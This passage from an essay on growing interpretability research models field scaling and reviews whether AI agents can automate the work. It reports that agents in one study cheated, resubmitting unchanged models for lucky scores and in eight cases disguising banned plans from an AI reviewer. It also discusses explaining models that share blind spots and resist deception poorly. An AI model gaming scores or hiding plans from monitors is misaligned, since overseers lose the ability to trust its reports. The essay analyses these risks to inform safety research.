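| Learning the basics and repeating published experiments on small models | A free online notebook |
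| Reading a model's written reasoning and varying its instructions | An open reasoning model |
| Training probes or patching activations in a medium-sized model | An open model and a rented processor |
| Training a sparse autoencoder on a very large model | The model's parameters and a large computing budget |
| Checking a closed model before release, or finding out why it misbehaved | The developer's cooperation, usually through a job there |
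| Building monitors into a product | A job at the developer and senior engineering skills |

The first three rows cover a lot of useful research. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability needs unusually little computing power compared with work on making frontier models more capable, because its researchers don't have to train language models. Even a tool that takes a lot of computing power to train, such as a sparse autoencoder, has to be trained only once, and many people can then use it with little computing power. For this kind of work, a funder can add researchers without adding much else.

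Outside funding does less for the last two rows, because a foundation can pay researchers to study open models but can't create jobs at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. MATS Research reports that AI companies keep research and implementation separate, and that nobody can study implementation from outside. A safety measure has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The companies mostly give this work to engineers they already employ. At some large organisations, headcount limits also stopped teams from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

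This could push a rapidly growing field towards research that is easy to do on open models, much as biologists kept returning to genes that were easy to study. The results would still be valuable if they carried over to frontier models. Where they didn't, a few dozen researchers with access to frontier models might contribute more than several hundred others.

### Work that has to be done in order

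The earlier estimates of what ten times as many people would achieve assumed that they could divide up all of the work. When they can't, the speed-up follows a formula that computer engineers use for processors, called Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work must be done in order and *n* times as many people divide up the rest perfectly,

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

In the earlier example, a task would occupy the field for 20 years. If a fifth of it must be done in order, that part takes four years however many people there are. With ten times as many people, the other 16 years of work take 1.6 years, so the whole task takes 5.6 years. The speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6 times.

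| Share done in order | Twice the people | Ten times | A hundred times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Duplicated work reduces the speedup further. If *λ* is 0.75, ten times as many people speed up the divisible part only 5.6-fold, and the task takes about 6.8 years.

The table also shows that the first additional people help most. If a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, the elasticity is 0.8 when the field begins to expand, which is close to proportional, but falls to 0.29 once the field has grown tenfold. Nearly proportional returns during a small expansion would therefore be weak evidence of similar returns during a large one.

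Nobody knows what share of interpretability research has to be done in order. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example of work that had to be. He supervised a paper on how very small networks carry out a mathematical task called group composition, which found evidence for his hypothesis. A second paper showed that this explanation was partly right but missed several important things. A third found that both earlier explanations were incomplete in the same way and offered a more rigorous one, which Nanda thinks he believes. Ten teams working at the same time might have reached that explanation sooner, but the later researchers knew where to look because of the earlier mistakes.

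Amodei has said that recent work on circuits has opened many directions to pursue in parallel, so the share of work that must be done in order is probably fairly low at the moment. Individual steps are also short. If a problem needs 50 experiments one after another and each takes two weeks, the work takes about two years. If each took six months, as an experiment on animals might, it would take 25 years. For work that must be done in order, faster experiments help more than extra people, and a funder can sometimes speed up experiments by paying for computing power.

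### Should extra people work on interpretability at all?

A researcher who joins interpretability could have worked on something else. Nanda thinks the field's appealing puzzles and good tutorials already draw too many safety researchers away from newer areas he finds promising. One is AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Another is building models with deliberate flaws to study. He also worries that few people seem excited about making AI safe in the first place, for instance by learning to supervise systems that are better than people at the task.

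*λ* gives a rough idea of how much this should matter. Suppose interpretability has four times as many researchers as another area, the two are equally important and otherwise alike, and *λ* is 0.75 in both. One more person then adds about 71% as much in interpretability as in the smaller area (4^(−0.25) ≈ 0.71). Someone who would be at least 41% more productive in interpretability should still choose it. If *λ* is 0.5, they would have to be twice as productive.

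Differences of that size between people are plausible. Nanda says he would be much less effective in another part of AI safety, partly because the quick results of interpretability experiments motivate him. He also thinks people overestimate how easily researchers can move between areas, and the NIH scientists who needed extra money to change topic are some evidence for that. He welcomes one of his former trainees now working on AI control, but he doesn't want people to conclude that interpretability should shrink drastically.

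The older essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more critical. It argues that interpretability tries to serve too many purposes at once, when researchers could work on each purpose directly. This objection has weakened since Nanda's team and Anthropic's turned to specific safety problems. The essay also warns that successful interpretability might help companies build more capable AI. That concern is harder to dismiss, since Potts counts improvements to AI systems among the field's successes.

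Amodei's call for more people in interpretability conflicts less with Nanda's advice than it seems to, because the two are mostly addressing different people. Amodei was writing to other AI companies, academics and neuroscientists, few of whom would otherwise have worked on AI control. A neuroscientist who moves into interpretability takes much less away from other AI safety work than a safety researcher who makes the same move. Amodei also sees a race between interpretability and model capabilities, so he probably values extra interpretability work more than Nanda does. They disagree about how much interpretability can achieve in time, which can't be determined from the size of the field.

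Recruits from outside AI safety still need supervision from people who could otherwise be doing research or training someone for another area. Experienced scientists need the least supervision if they can teach themselves the basics in a month, work on open models and choose their own problems. Spending money to attract them and give them computing power would avoid several of the field's bottlenecks, while another few hundred fellowships for beginners would mostly lengthen the wait for supervisors.

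## Can AI systems supply the missing researchers?

A shortage of supervisors limits how fast interpretability can add researchers, but that would matter much less if AI agents could do the research. An agent is an AI model that can run code, read the results and decide what to do next. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies, and a new copy needs no further training. Research effort could then grow with spending on computing power instead of the number of trained researchers.

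Agents are also cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running one at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Running an agent around the clock for a year would cost about $35,000, so the $500,000 cost of a researcher-year used earlier would pay for 14 agents. This estimate leaves out the cost of the processors that run the experiments, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's.

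### Which steps agents can do

Early work on automation focused on labelling features. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A sparse autoencoder extracts the features. A language model then reads passages that strongly activate one of them and suggests what it represents, such as code that handles files. Another model uses that description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. If the predictions don't match the feature's real activity, the first model tries again.

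People could not label all 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet by hand. At ten minutes each, it would take about 2,500 researcher-years, more than twice the field's entire past effort under the slow-growth estimate.

Software can also find circuits. Some programs cut connections inside a model and keep those that matter to its answer, while faster ones estimate each connection's importance. This identifies the parts of a circuit, but someone still has to work out what each part does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do that too. They used 84 small networks trained to follow written programs, so they knew the role of each of the 163 components. An agent recorded each component's activity, proposed a role for it, designed an experiment to test the idea, and tried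 again if the test failed.

The best agent picked the right one of five broad roles for 79% of the components, and another worked out the overall task of 83% of the circuits. But 44% of the components had the same role and the average circuit had only two components, which made these tasks easier. The agents' more detailed descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually made sensible first guesses but then planned incomplete tests or wrote code that failed.

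In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on six circuits that human experts had already explained. The agent often agreed with the experts, but designing its own experiments gave it no clear advantage, since the same AI model did about as well with a fixed set of results and a single attempt. The model had also memorised at least one of the published circuits, so some of the agreement may have been recall. In other cases, the experts may have been wrong. They had described one component as focusing on the previous token, but it focused most strongly on that token in only 42% of the 150 examples that Haklay and colleagues checked.

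Wang and colleagues collected their 13,000 studies for Mechanist, a system that automates most of a research project. One agent proposes a hypothesis, and another designs and runs experiments using a library of 32 standard methods. A third checks the data and tests whether the result holds with other methods or models, and a fourth decides what to revise.

Wang and colleagues gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the papers or their code, and had it design experiments to test them. Human experts gave it average scores of 83% to 92% for its data, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Mechanist scored lower on safety papers, at 67%.

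Mechanist also produced findings of its own. In a small language model, Pythia-1B, it found a component that helps the model track what other people believe. When Mechanist disabled it, accuracy on questions about people's mistaken beliefs fell from 86% to 34%, while the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. Strengthening components of this kind improved answers by a net 15.3% in a model with 410 million parameters, but by only 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion. The benefit might be smaller still in a frontier model.

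This is the best evidence so far that agents can do interpretability research from start to finish. However, the system's developers ran the evaluation, and the experts judged its work on claims that other researchers had chosen. An AI model rated how original its hypotheses were. Wang and colleagues recommend that people keep setting the goals and the standards for judging results.

### Research with and without a score

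Two studies outside mechanistic interpretability give a better idea of the kinds of research that agents can do alone. In one, Chen and colleagues studied post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. They assigned teams of five agents to ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several safety tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

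For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on other abilities. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents with people.

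In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of AI usage and separate computing power to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

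The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed faulty computing set-ups. But the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other failed to build its assigned detector and concluded from a few attempts that the approach could not work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

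Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway way. Still, a different model with different software made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions. Both questions were close to mechanistic interpretability but not strictly part of it. One was about controlling a model's personality traits by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting a drop in accuracy, with access to the model's internal activity.

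Agents therefore seem much better at improving a score than at deciding what would answer a question. This is a problem for interpretability because its usual metrics are poor. Korznikov and colleagues' tests suggest that an agent could raise an autoencoder's explained variance for weeks without finding many real features. Finding planted flaws, as in AuditBench, would be a better target because an agent can succeed only by identifying the right flaw.

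Copies of an agent may also duplicate one another's work. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach, which suggests a low *λ* for AI labour. However, the scores kept rising even as the agents' ideas became slightly less varied.

### When people can check only some of the results

If every finding needs both an experiment and a check by a person, cheap experiments help only until the checkers run out of time. The number of findings people can rely on is then

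the smaller of (experiments, checks) × the share of results that are correct.

Suppose a field runs 1,000 experiments a year and checks them all, which takes a fifth of its researchers' time. If 20% of the experiments give a correct new explanation, the field gains 200 explanations a year. Now suppose agents take over all the other work and run 100 times as many experiments, while the researchers spend all their time on checking. The researchers can check five times as many results as before, but that is only 5,000 of the 100,000 the agents produce.

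If the agents' results are as good as the old ones, the field gains 1,000 explanations a year, a fivefold rather than a hundredfold increase. If only 5% of the agents' results are correct, it gains 250, a quarter more than before. Doubling the number of checkers would then double the gain, but doubling the number of agents would add nothing.

An automatic filter could help by selecting which results people check. The table assumes that 5% of the agents' results are correct. The weak filter passes 50% of the correct results and 40% of the wrong ones. The good filter passes 80% of the correct results and 5% of the wrong ones.

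| How people choose 5,000 results to check | Share of checked results that are correct | Correct explanations a year |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 250 |
| From those that pass the weak filter | 6% | 310 |
| From those that pass the good filter | 46% | 2,290 |

With the good filter, the field gains about 11 times as many explanations as it did without agents. A better filter therefore helps much more than additional agents, just as drug companies can benefit more from better laboratory tests than from testing more compounds.

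Checking open-ended research currently takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each needed days of reviewing and an expert in the exact question. Checking is easier when researchers already know the answer, and in Khan and colleagues' study AI judges agreed closely with human ones. Haklay and colleagues propose an automatic test for cases where nobody knows the answer. The test swaps the weights of two components, which should barely change the model's output if they do the same job. Experts' groupings of components did better on this test than random ones. But even when the test shows that two components do the same job, it can't show what that job is.

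Computing power can be a bottleneck in the same way. Each attempt in Chen and colleagues' study took about half an hour on a specialised processor, so a hundred times as many attempts would take a hundred times as much processor time.

### When the model doing the explaining is wrong

Using one model to explain another creates problems that hiring more checkers may not solve. Barez and colleagues warn that an explaining model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it labels, and that researchers may trust its reports too much because they look rigorous. If developers use those explanations to improve the next explaining model, they may reinforce the mistakes.

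*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if no AI system is trying to mislead anyone. When developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same errors. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. Three copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it one time in ten.

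Chen and colleagues confirmed that their AI agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI model that reviewed proposals. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A model that tried to hide a dangerous feature in its successor would be a much more serious problem, and Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability as poor at resisting deception.

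Their survey proposes five kinds of safeguard:

- People review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged.
- The system explains the same feature several times, using different models, and tests some explanations by changing the network's activity.
- Auditors plant features designed to fool the system and see whether it gives the wrong explanation.
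- The system reports how confident it is, and auditors measure its error rate on features they already understand.
- Regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until people or experiments have confirmed it, and repeat the analysis when the model changes.

Checking a random sample of explanations can show roughly how many are wrong, but not which of the unchecked ones are. If 10% of a random 5,000 explanations out of 100,000 were wrong, about 9,500 of the other 95,000 would probably be wrong too. That error rate might be acceptable in a rough map of a model, but not in evidence that the model contains nothing dangerous. Using several models to write the explanations helps less if they were trained in similar ways. Planted features give auditors a known answer to check against, though real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones.

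### Does AI labour narrow the gap?

Agents can speed up interpretability and still leave it further behind, because they also help build the models it has to explain.

Some evidence suggests that safety research can keep up. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and raising it did not require anyone to understand the model.

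The evidence that agents speed up model development is also incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues cite a demonstration in which agents beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but note that OpenAI's 81-page report on the model does not mention this.

Model development probably has the advantage because its goals are easier to measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can train a model, test its abilities and adjust the training straight away. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will behave well once people depend on it, but they have to rely on substitute measures. Chen and colleagues likewise expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since some failures may appear only when a model works on a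 task for days.

Developers could try to favour safety research. Anthropic limited the ability of its model Fable 5 to do frontier AI research. But such restrictions can also affect outside researchers, and Kirgis and colleagues could not include Anthropic's strongest model in their study.

The earlier calculation shows how much the balance matters. With 200 researchers and a third of findings lapsing each year, the field's stock of useful work settled at 600 researcher-years. Suppose agents make those researchers five times as productive but also speed up model development, so that two-thirds of findings lapse each year. The stock then settles at 1,500 researcher-years, 2.5 times as large. If agents raise useful output by only a quarter, as in the example without a filter, and two-thirds of findings still lapse each year, the stock settles at 375. The field would then understand current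 models less well than if nobody had used AI agents for interpretability or model development.
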